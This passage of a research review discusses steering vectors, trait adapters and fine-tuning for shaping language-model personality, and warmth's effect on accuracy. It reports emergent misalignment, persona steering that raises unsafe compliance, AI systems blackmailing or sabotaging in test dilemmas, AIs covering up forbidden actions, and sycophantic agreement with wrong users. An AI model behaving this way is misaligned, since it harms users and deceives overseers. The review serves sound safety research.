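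Counting a model's actions avoids the influence of judges' stereotypes. Yap built vectors for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk-taking and deference, and counted how often the steered model asked its user for help and how often it used other tools. All five vectors mainly affected whether the model acted independently or consulted the user. The autonomy and deference vectors both made it ask less and do more on its own, even though the two traits sound like opposites. The tool-use and risk-taking vectors were almost at right angles (cosine −0.017), yet both reduced requests for help. Judges' stereotypes can't explain these results, so at least some of the entanglement is in the models.

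### The case for independent control

Several studies have found Big Five vectors that barely overlap. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* (2025) compared three sets of traits across three model families. It measured effective rank, which is 100% when the vectors spread evenly over as many dimensions as there are vectors. The Big Five and the Myers–Briggs types scored 97–99%, while a set of traits that no psychologist had designed scored 85%. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported an average cosine of about 0.09 between Big Five vectors in one Llama model.

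These results are hard to reconcile with the substantial overlap that Bhandari and colleagues found. The studies used different text and layers. Bhandari and colleagues also combined directions from many layers, then projected them onto a smaller space meant to capture what the traits share, which could increase the overlap. If that space has fewer than five dimensions, five vectors in it can't all be at right angles to one another, so the vectors they finally added may not have been fully independent after treatment.

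The disagreement about geometry may matter little in practice. In the 2025 analysis, removing the remaining overlap with Gram–Schmidt changed behaviour only negligibly. This is unsurprising for the Big Five, whose vectors were already almost perpendicular and so hardly changed. The result is more informative for the improvised set, which had more overlap to remove. Bhandari and colleagues began with a different geometry and reached much the same result.

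Feng and colleagues make the stronger claim that traits can be added and subtracted like numbers. Adding the vector for "outgoing" to the one for "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the "compassionate" vector from the "outgoing" one kept extraversion high and reduced agreeableness.

To test whether the two traits could be changed independently, they held the outgoing vector at a strength of 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. On a 100-point scale, agreeableness changed by about 5.3 points per unit and extraversion by only 0.6. This is the best evidence that a vector can shift one trait with little effect on another, but it covers only one of the ten pairs of traits. The model also scored 91 for agreeableness before they varied anything, so there was little room to raise the trait.

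Another of their results suggests that the two vectors interact. Without the outgoing vector, applying the compassionate vector at strength −1 cut compassion from 90.8 to 71.8. With the outgoing vector on, applying it at the same strength cut agreeableness only from 91.0 to 85.3. The outgoing vector seems to have prevented most of the loss, unless the two experiments used different questions.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, October 2026) keeps the original vectors and changes the coordinates instead. The method describes the model's activity as a mixture of the steering vectors plus a remainder, so each trait gets its own coordinate. It then sets the coordinates to chosen values, from −1 for the low end of a trait to 1 for the high end, and converts the result back into ordinary activity.

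With the earlier vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), a model activity of (2, 1) equals 1.25a + 1.25b, so both coordinates are 1.25. Setting the first coordinate to 3 changes the activity to (3.75, 1) and leaves the second at 1.25, so by that measure the second trait has not changed. But the push was still along a, as in ordinary steering, and it raised the activity's projection onto b from 2 to 3.05. The algebra guarantees that the coordinates are independent, but it takes an experiment to show whether behaviour follows them.

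Ogasawara and colleagues mostly used Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, and multiple-choice questions about tendencies such as seeking power or wealth. For pairs of closely related traits, they measured how much one trait varied as they steered the other. The new method reduced this variation by nearly half, from 1.51 to 0.83. It also reduced it from 0.57 to 0.22 for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness, whose vectors already hardly overlapped, so much of the benefit must come from setting each trait to a fixed level instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. Orthogonalising the vectors mainly ensured that the order of steering no longer mattered.

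The experiments show that steering for power-seeking disturbs steering for wealth-seeking less than it used to. They measured only traits that had their own vectors, so they don't show what happens to traits without one, such as honesty or humour. A designer who wants to keep every other trait the same would need a vector for each of them.

Warmth and sycophancy remained partly tied even inside the set. Steering against sycophancy alone cut the sycophancy score from 85 to 46, but it also cut warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. Steering toward warmth as well raised the warmth score only to 30 with the ordinary method and 43 with the new one. A plot of the examples behind the two vectors suggests why. Hardly any were warm without also being sycophantic, so the method can't easily find a direction for that combination.

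### The same vector in other situations

A steering vector may shift a trait in one test but have little effect in another. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They had it play 406 fictional characters and found directions that predicted each character's Big Five scores, with little overlap between traits. When the model chose the five statements that best described it from a list of ten, the extraversion vector reliably shifted its choices. The vectors had limited influence on longer, open-ended answers, and a few cues in the prompt could easily override the steering.

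Steering vectors can also weaken when the task changes. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) used short questions to build vectors for 36 writing styles, then applied them while two models summarised documents and wrote emails. Many of the vectors had a much weaker effect on these tasks. Formal tone was among the easiest styles to steer and rhyme among the hardest, perhaps because formality affects every sentence while rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines.

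They also applied up to four vectors at once. Each added vector weakened the styles and made the text less coherent, and orthogonalising the vectors did not prevent this. This is a serious obstacle to cancelling side effects, because changing only openness in the Llama matrix above would take five vectors at once.

The effect of a steering vector also depends on the role the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* describes an experiment that rebuilt the same trait vectors while models played different characters. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness differed between characters, and the differences affected steering. Researchers usually build vectors from a model's default assistant personality, so they may work less well when a user asks the model to be someone else.

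A model's training also limits which traits can move. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to steer 53 traits in two open-weight models. Some, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were already so strong that steering added little. Of 19 general traits, 16 could be steered in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. Feng and colleagues found a similar limit in another model, where a vector for self-interest raised the trait from 7.7 to only 12.6 out of 100. Safety training probably explains the resistance.

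Zeng and colleagues then steered Qwen3-8B toward two general traits at once, testing all 171 pairs. The traits in a pair sometimes weakened each other, but only when the model normally showed neither. The researchers used the maximum strength for both vectors, so some of these failures may have come from steering the model too strongly.

### Prompts, vectors and safety

Steering a trait can change how often a model refuses harmful requests, even when the trait seems unrelated to safety. Feng and colleagues tested this on a standard set of harmful requests. Their unsteered model gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of them. Steering toward inventiveness raised the rate to 29.8%, and steering toward nervousness lowered it to 21.1%.

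A designer might hope to avoid the problem by describing the trait in a prompt, or might test a personality with prompts and then install it with a vector. Li and colleagues compared the two methods, using 25 personalities defined by their Big Five traits and about 380 harmful requests. Averaged over the personalities, the share of unsafe answers was:

| Model | Described in a prompt | Added with vectors |
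|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 3.5% |

Vectors were far more dangerous than prompts in Llama, but prompts were more dangerous in the other three models. With prompts, the riskiest personalities were largely the same across models, and low conscientiousness was near the top in all four. With vectors, there was no such general ranking.

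Llama gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time when a prompt described a personality high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness, and 81.8% of the time when vectors produced that personality. The second figure was the highest for any personality, including one that combined narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. The unsafe answers were coherent and on topic, so the model had not simply broken down.

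Li and colleagues checked in two ways whether the gap arose only because vectors have a stronger effect than prompts. They adjusted the strength until both methods expressed the personality equally on harmless questions, and the gap remained. When they cut the strength to a quarter, steering was safer overall than prompting, but the ranking of personalities was still reversed. The result also appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, where vectors for this personality led to 60% unsafe answers, compared with 28.8% for a neutral one. It did not appear clearly in a second reasoning model.

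Prompting and steering also leave the model in different internal states. At the layers most important for safety, activity under two kinds of prompting was very similar (cosines of 0.83 to 0.92), while activity under steering was not (0.11 to 0.20). In Llama, the conscientiousness vector points partly away from the direction associated with refusing requests, so adding it makes refusal less likely. One possible reason is that text about conscientious people often shows them doing what others ask. A prompt that describes a conscientious assistant can also suggest following rules, but a vector adds whatever differences happened to separate the two sets of text used to build it.

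Li and colleagues suggest checking the angle between a trait vector and the refusal direction as an early warning before testing a model's behaviour. For single traits in Llama, the angle was a useful guide to which vectors were dangerous. It was less useful for combinations of traits in Qwen3.5-9B, where the combined effect was not just the sum of the separate effects.

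## Does training a trait into a model work better than steering?

Steering leaves a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged, so the trait lasts only as long as someone keeps adding the steering vector. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model on more examples. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, from a course on training language models, ranks prompting, steering and training in increasing order of effect and effort. Feng and colleagues report that their steering vectors performed as well as fine-tuning, which conflicts with part of that ranking. For a designer who wants to change only one trait, side effects matter more than strength. Training has done better than steering on side effects in some tests, but it also introduces unintended changes.

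### Several bad traits from one set of wrong answers

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes experiments on two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers built steering vectors for three traits they called evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information). They then fine-tuned the models on data likely to bring out such traits. Training on one dataset, which contained only maths questions with wrong answers, produced all three. Earlier work had found a similar effect, known as emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code became malicious in many other contexts.

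The team first tried to undo the personality change after fine-tuning, by subtracting the trait's vector while the model answered questions. This worked, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. They then tried adding the bad trait's vector during training and removing it once training was over. The model picked up much less of the trait, with little or no loss on MMLU. They call this method preventative steering and compare it to a vaccine.

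Researchers can also use the same vectors to spot some unwanted trait changes before training begins. They measured how far the answers in a dataset differed, along a trait's vector, from the answers the model would have given. This difference predicted which traits each dataset would bring out. In a large collection of real conversations, the method flagged requests for romantic or sexual roleplay as likely to increase sycophancy, and answers to vague questions as likely to increase hallucination. Some of these examples looked harmless to people, and a language model acting as judge had also missed them.

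### Why a push toward a trait can prevent it

Training adjusts the weights until the model produces the answers in the dataset. If a vector already pushes the model part of the way, the weights have less to learn. As a rough approximation:

change in the weights' effect = change the training answers call for − change the vector supplies

Suppose the model needs 3 units of evil to produce the wrong answers it is trained on. If the vector supplies all 3, the weights learn none, so none remains when the researchers remove the vector. If the vector supplies only 2, the weights learn the remaining 1.

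The same subtraction works with good examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude models on examples of ethical behaviour. Misbehaviour fell further when they put an instruction to stop at nothing before the well-behaved answers than without it. If the answers require −2 units of ruthlessness and the instruction adds +1, training has to shift the weights by −3.

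A designer can therefore add too much of a vector during training. If the training answers are harmless, a model needs no evil to produce them, so adding the evil vector should push the weights too far the other way. In a preliminary check, the Anthropic researchers trained a model on correct medical advice while adding the evil vector. Its MMLU score was 72.3, compared with 72.4 before any fine-tuning and 68.8 after fine-tuning without the vector. Training cut its rate of medical mistakes from 12% to 4% with or without the vector. Adding the vector did no visible harm to the model's competence, though these tests could not have detected a change in other traits.

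Training with an imprecise vector should also change other traits. For example, if the evil vector also makes the model refuse fewer requests, the model learns during training to refuse more to compensate, and the extra refusals remain after the vector is removed. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested for such effects in Llama and Qwen models and found that steering did affect refusals. It mostly made the models safer, except with the sycophancy vector in Llama.

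The audit also found preventive steering weaker than the original experiments suggest. Fine-tuning on flawed data raised the share of answers showing the target trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventive steering kept the text coherent but removed only part of this increase. Subtracting vectors brought the share below 6% in almost every case, though in one of them Llama's coherence fell to 40%. The comparison favors subtraction because the researchers applied it to the original models, which had little of the trait to remove. They also ran each test only once.

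Preventive steering strong enough to block an unwanted trait might also block what the designer wanted the model to learn. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) therefore measures both effects for preventive steering and several rival methods in nine set-ups. It tried preventive steering at strengths 1 and 5, and 5 worked better.

### Ten trait adapters

Preventive steering keeps a trait out of a model, but a designer who wants to add one can train a trait adapter, a small set of extra weights that strengthens or weakens the trait. *Personality Vector* (2025) had already shown the basic idea with full-sized models by fine-tuning a model on each Big Five trait, subtracting the original weights, and adding a scaled version of the difference to other models.

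An adapter does the same by training far fewer numbers. A weight matrix, W, with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries. Training adjusts only two thin matrices, whose product, ΔW, is added to W. If one is 4,000 by 64 and the other is 64 by 4,000, they contain 512,000 numbers in total.

Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, trained ten such adapters, one to raise and one to lower each of the Big Five:

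1. They wrote a short description of the character they wanted. It told the model that it was high in openness, for example, that it was not low in openness, and that it did not vary on the other four traits.
2. A separate teacher model wrote two answers to each question, one showing the trait and one showing its opposite. Training made the first kind of answer more likely and the second less likely.
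3. The model then trained on text in which it reflected on its own character and talked to itself.

In earlier versions, the model being trained wrote the answers to avoid. Results were cleaner and links between traits were weaker when the teacher wrote both answers in each pair, presumably because the answers then differed less in ways unrelated to the trait.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct most thoroughly. Each adapter changed its target trait more than any other, but also changed some of the others. This is better than what Bhandari and colleagues achieved with vectors in a Llama model, where steering toward openness changed neuroticism more than openness. The two teams used different questions and judges, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

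Adapters can be scaled and added like numbers:

new W = W + s₁ × ΔW₁ + s₂ × ΔW₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the designer's settings, and a negative setting reverses an adapter. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, sounds increasingly frustrated and desperate when it cannot solve a puzzle. Applying the adapter that lowers neuroticism made it sound calmer, and so did applying the one that raises neuroticism at a setting of −1.

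Combining an adapter that lowers conscientiousness with one that raises extraversion left each of those two traits close to where its own adapter alone had put it. The effects on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism were harder to predict. This limits attempts to cancel side effects, because the calculation depends on adding up the effects on untargeted traits, which added up least reliably.

The total size of the adapter settings also matters. The researchers gave Llama five adapters at once, one for each trait, and found that its MMLU score was unlikely to fall much if the settings added up to about 2 or less. Larger totals made losses much more likely.

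This limit determines how much entanglement a designer can correct. Suppose each of two adapters moves the other's trait c times as far as its own. Raising one trait by 1 while holding the other fixed requires adapter settings of 1/(1 − c²) and −c/(1 − c²), whose absolute values add up to 1/(1 − c). With c = 0.8, as in the first invented matrix, the total is 5, far above Llama's limit. The total stays within 2 only if c is 0.5 or less.

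Larger models lost less ability at the same settings, so they may leave more room for correction. But the researchers measured personality in most of these models only with a multiple-choice questionnaire, which can be a poor predictor of how a model behaves.

Trained traits may last better than prompted ones in a long conversation. Baines and colleagues lowered Llama's openness in several ways and tracked it over 15 turns. A prompt worked at first, but the model drifted back to its usual level. A trained adapter kept openness low throughout. So did activation capping, a form of steering that limits how far a model's activity can move in a chosen direction. The text stayed slightly more coherent with the adapter. The team did not match the strength of the methods, so the comparison shows which effects lasted but not which method was more powerful.

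### Cancelling a side effect

Lowering agreeableness with an adapter made the model comply with more harmful requests, although a less agreeable model might be expected to refuse more. This may be because the description the researchers trained on defined agreeableness as altruism and concern for others as well as trust and compliance, so lowering the trait removed some of the concern along with the compliance.

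By contrast, raising agreeableness made Llama harder to trick with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. But it also made Llama refuse more harmless requests. None of the ten adapters on its own reduced successful jailbreaks while keeping needless refusals low.

Baines and colleagues then combined the adapters for agreeableness and conscientiousness, adjusting the strength of each. Jailbreaks still succeeded less often, and needless refusals rose only slightly. This is the clearest case so far of a designer using one trait to correct a side effect of another.

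It is less clear why the combination worked. The conscientiousness adapter had almost no effect on needless refusals by itself, so adding the two adapters' separate effects cannot explain why the refusals caused by agreeableness disappeared. The two adapters may interact. Scaling may also have helped, because a weaker agreeableness adapter would cause fewer needless refusals even without the second adapter. Testing agreeableness alone at the strength used in the combination would separate these explanations.

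The result is almost the reverse of the one for steering vectors with the same pair of traits. In *Persona Non Grata*, those vectors made Llama give far more unsafe answers than a prompt describing the same personality did. The adapters behaved much more like the prompt. One likely reason is that the teacher model wrote its answers while following a written description, so the adapter learned to imitate a prompted character. If so, adapters may also have the dangers of prompts, which were riskier than vectors in most of the models in that study.

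### A control adapter that changed behaviour

A fair test of an adapter needs a control, like the placebo in a drug trial. Baines and colleagues trained an eleventh adapter in the same way as the others, but with a description telling the model not to vary on any of the Big Five. It should have had no effect, but it changed how frustrated Gemma became and how often Llama apologised when a user wrongly accused it of a mistake. On that test of sycophancy, the control had almost as large an effect as the adapter for higher agreeableness.

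Suppose, with invented figures, that the agreeableness adapter changes the rate of wrong apologies by 10 percentage points and the control changes it by 9. Higher agreeableness would seem to have a large effect on sycophancy if the adapter were compared only with the original model, but 9 of the 10 points come from the training method and only 1 from the trait. Many studies of trained personalities compare only with the original model, so they risk counting effects of the method as effects of the trait.

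Telling a model not to vary may itself make its answers flatter and more moderate, though something else in the training could also be responsible. The researchers compared the weight changes of all ten adapters and found one direction in which every adapter had moved away from the original model. They hoped this direction represented the method's unwanted effect and moved the adapters back along it, but the traits disappeared too.

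### Are the Big Five the right settings?

The Big Five describe how people differ, but a language model's behaviour may vary in other ways. For example, the dominant pattern in Ong and colleagues' matrices ran from elaborate to terse, which matches none of the five traits.

Baines and colleagues looked for a model's own traits by starting from its behaviour. They generated 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each, in which Llama talked to simulated users with 25 types of personality in 100 scenarios. At the end of each conversation they asked 72 questions about the assistant's manner, each with two possible answers. They then used factor analysis, a method that groups questions whose answers tend to go together. Four groups emerged:

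| Factor | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Tone | The manner in which the model addresses the user |
| Initiative | How far it takes the lead |
| Didacticism | How much it lectures or teaches |
| Epistemic caution | How carefully it treats uncertain claims |

The questions within each group agreed fairly well with one another (0.72 to 0.87, where 1 is the maximum). The factors partly reappeared in other models and when a Qwen model answered the questions about Llama's conversations. Initiative explained the most variation. Yap's steering experiments give it some independent support, since all five vectors he built mainly affected whether the model acted on its own or consulted its user.

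Settings based on these factors might avoid combining behaviours that are separate in a model. A designer who wants an assistant to lecture less has no obvious Big Five trait to lower. Lowering conscientiousness might help, but it could also make the assistant careless.

Training was no cleaner than steering for initiative, the one factor the researchers tried to train. The adapter for more initiative worked, but the adapter for less was weaker and less specific. Both lowered epistemic caution. In a cross-effect matrix, reversing a setting should reverse all its effects, so the drop in both directions suggests another influence. For example, if the training method lowered caution by 2 regardless of the target, and more initiative lowered it by another 1, the adapter for more initiative would lower caution by 3 and the adapter for less would lower it by 1.

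The four factors describe what varies together when a model talks to different people, but they don't show what will change together when someone trains it. Correlations between people are a poor guide to the effects of an intervention for the same reason. The researchers' method of factor analysis also allows the factors to be correlated, so they may not be fully separate even in the untrained model.

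*The Assistant Axis* (2026) built a larger map, using opposing instructions to produce vectors for 240 traits, such as speculative, dramatic and acerbic, and then looking for the main dimensions along which the vectors varied. Zeng and colleagues conclude from their experiments that traits are better represented as a map than as a set of sliders, because training has already made some traits strong and others hard to reach. These limits are not fixed, because when their usual method could not produce a vector for a trait, they could sometimes take one from a related, fine-tuned model.

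An adapter also depends on concepts the model already has. Baines and colleagues tried their method on a model trained on nothing written after 1930. It failed until they rewrote the trait descriptions in the language of the period, and even then only some of the adapters worked. A brain-like AI would form its own concepts as it learned, so its designers might not know which descriptions would match them until well into its training.

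### How far does trained character carry over?

A successful single-trait change appears wherever the trait matters and leaves other traits alone. The tests of adapters mostly measured whether other traits stayed the same. Work on Claude gives more evidence about whether a change appears across situations.

Kutasov and colleagues studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained it on different examples:

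| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning and more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone helped little, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding reasons made them much more effective. In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it. These examples looked quite different from the test, but they worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas similar to those in the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit of its overall behaviour.

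Before training, Claude rewrote the advice in each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

In other experiments, researchers trained the models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

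Training directly on the test situation made the test results misleading. After training on artificial dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Someone who tested only for blackmail would have thought Sonnet 4.5's character had changed.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, wrote that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other AIs attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

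The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over unusually well. They warn, however, that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that they don't fully understand why the methods work. Lindsey's remark is a general judgement about many attempts, so it is weaker evidence about any particular method than a measured result would be.

Wrong maths answers can spread several bad traits, while examples of good behaviour sometimes teach little. This may be because a model learns from an example what kind of character would produce it. Confidently giving a wrong answer to an easy question suggests someone careless or dishonest. Declining to blackmail an engineer suggests much less, since decent people, timid people and people who suspect a test would all decline. If the example includes the reasons for declining, fewer of these characters fit it.

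A model's character may also be tied to its name. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a fictional dilemma when the AI in the story was not called Claude. After training on the constitution, models still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they believe. Trained traits, like steering vectors, may therefore weaken when a user asks the model to play someone else.

The methods that carry over best to new situations may be the least suitable for changing one trait. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to give Claude such a detailed picture of its character that training on a few characteristics would bring out all the rest. That is useful for a developer who wants the entire character, but it would be a large cross-effect for someone who wants to raise empathy and leave everything else unchanged.

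Narrower training can sometimes generalize too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they largely preserved general ability. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But a test of general ability would not show whether a model that stopped flattering users had also become colder toward them.

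The effect of fine-tuning can depend on what a model was trained on beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they were meant to behave, then fine-tuned both in the same way. The models adopted different values. Designers might be able to use this to weaken unwanted links between traits, for example with documents about a character who is kind but willing to disagree. It also means that a trait adapter may have different side effects in two models, even if they have the same design.

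## Does making a model more empathetic make it less accurate?

Training a language model to sound warmer can make it less accurate and more likely to agree with users who are wrong. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the warmth itself and how much from the training. Better data could prevent the damage caused by training, but if warmth itself is the cause, a designer who increases it has to deal with the side effect.

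### Five models trained to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 conversations between ChatGPT and its users. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 answers with more empathy, reassurance and informal language, without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations.

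Before training, the models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions made more mistakes on all four tests:

| Test | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.43 points.

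The researchers then added personal remarks to the same questions. When the user expressed sadness, for example by mentioning bad news, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

In another version, the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. It was 6.8 points higher even when the user expressed no belief or emotion, so extra agreement with the user (sycophancy) accounts for perhaps 4 of the 11 points.

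The averages hide large differences between models. An earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, gives the loss of accuracy for each one, in percentage points:

| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User is sad and states a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
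| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

Sadness made the gap much wider in three models but narrower in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. The finding that warm models fail sad users most therefore holds on average, but not for every model.

### Four checks

Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks to find out whether warmth was really the cause.

The researchers first tested whether training had damaged the models in general. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on a test of school mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only these standard tests would have missed most of the problem.

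The warm models also gave shorter answers, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter answers tended to contain more errors. But adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

For the most important check, the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The change in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, depending on the model and the type of question. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the comparisons. If fine-tuning on these conversations were enough to make a model less accurate, the cold models' accuracy should have dropped too.

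According to the 2025 version, the researchers made the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones. This strengthens the check, because any factual mistakes that GPT-4o made while adding warmth would probably have carried over into the cold answers. The comparison is weaker for GPT-4o itself, because the researchers had to train its cold version at a lower learning rate, which may do less damage.

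Finally, they instructed three of the models to be warm, without changing any weights. Accuracy often fell, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. In the 2025 figures, Qwen-32B lost 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a false belief, while Llama-70B gained 4.4 points on plain questions.

Refusals may have distorted the comparison, because the researchers mostly left them out of the error rates. The original Llama-70B declined 633 medical questions, while the warm version declined only 50. If the original avoided the hardest questions, its accuracy looks better than it was. This can't explain the whole effect, because GPT-4o declined about equally often before and after training and still became less accurate.

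### A control with the original answers

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the warmth study lacked a necessary control. Fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks that differ from its training data, whatever the tone. To measure this effect, they trained models on the same kind of conversations but left ChatGPT's original answers unchanged.

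They used 15,870 conversations and three models with about 8 billion parameters each, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each model had one version trained on the original answers and another trained on warm rewrites. These are the changes in score for two of the models, in percentage points:

| Test | Llama, original answers | Llama, warm answers | DeepSeek, original answers | DeepSeek, warm answers |
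|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | −14 | +2 | −27 | −23 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −3 | −2 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | −16 | −8 | −26 | −11 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −10 | −9 |

Training on the original answers often did at least as much damage as training on the warm ones. The two studies share four sets of questions, which gives twelve comparisons across the three models. The warm version did at least as well as the control in eight of them.

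Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was a mismatch between training on long conversations and testing mostly on single questions. They don't claim that tone is irrelevant. A third version, whose tone varied with the type of question, did better than the warm one on some tests but showed less empathy in counselling.

Their evidence on sycophancy is much weaker. They asked the models for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research after a fictional user had given a view. Before any training, Llama agreed with the user about 96% of the time and the other two models at least 93% of the time, so warmth could hardly have made them more sycophantic on this test. The questions also had no agreed answer, so the test doesn't show whether a warm model would endorse a factual mistake.

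### What each control can establish

The two studies differ in more than their controls:

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 |
| Models | Five, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o | Three, all with about 8 billion parameters |
| Tests | Four factual tests, with and without emotions and false beliefs | Eleven tests, including mathematics, code, safety and counselling |
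| Control | The same conversations with cold answers | The same conversations with the original answers |

If the effects simply add up, the change in accuracy after warm or cold training is:

change after warm training = effect of the training + effect of warmth

change after cold training = effect of the training + effect of coldness

On plain questions, Qwen-32B lost 9.7 points of accuracy after warm training and 1.2 after cold training. These figures fit two explanations. The training itself may have lowered accuracy by 1.2 points and warmth by another 8.5, with coldness having no effect. Or the training may have lowered it by 9.7 points, with warmth having no effect and coldness raising it by 8.5.

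The cold control shows that tone matters, but it can't separate these explanations because it doesn't show whether warm answers are worse than neutral ones. If the damage came only from the training, coldness would have to cancel nearly all of it, which would be a coincidence. Still, coldness may have some benefit of its own, because Llama-70B became about 7 points more accurate than the original after cold training. The instructions for the cold rewrites were to give efficient, clear information as well as to reduce warmth.

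A model trained on the original answers gives a direct estimate of the effect of the training. But those answers came straight from ChatGPT, while the warm ones were also rewritten, which may have tidied the text or changed it in other ways. A better control, which neither team tried, would rewrite every answer in a neutral style.

The control also measures only the damage done by Shi and colleagues' own training, which used about ten times as many conversations as the warmth study used for its open models, and twice the learning rate. Training on fewer conversations at a lower learning rate could have done much less damage.

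The results for Llama-8B, the only model in both studies, conflict less than the titles suggest. In the warmth study, it lost almost no accuracy on plain questions but 13 points when the user was sad. Shi and colleagues also found that warmth did little extra damage on plain questions. They never gave emotional questions to the models trained on ChatGPT conversations, so they did not test the condition in which Llama-8B had done badly.

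Instructing a model to be warm leaves its weights unchanged, so a mismatch in training data can't explain the effects. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama the warm instructions from the earlier study, its score on TruthfulQA fell from 74% to 58% and its accuracy in medical reasoning fell from 43% to 22%. But its mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, possibly because the detailed instructions helped a weak model organise its work. The same instructions reduced GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%, although that test requires an exact match and may have penalised chatty wording.

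These results suggest that warmth can do harm, and they show that its effect depends on the model and the task. Ibrahim and colleagues do not appear to have published a response to the criticism.

### Matching the training to the task

Shi and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage. They collected 4,803 training examples from ten sources that resembled the tests, and had GPT-4o answer each one twice. One set of answers was warm throughout. The other was direct for mathematics and logic, firm when a user was mistaken, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

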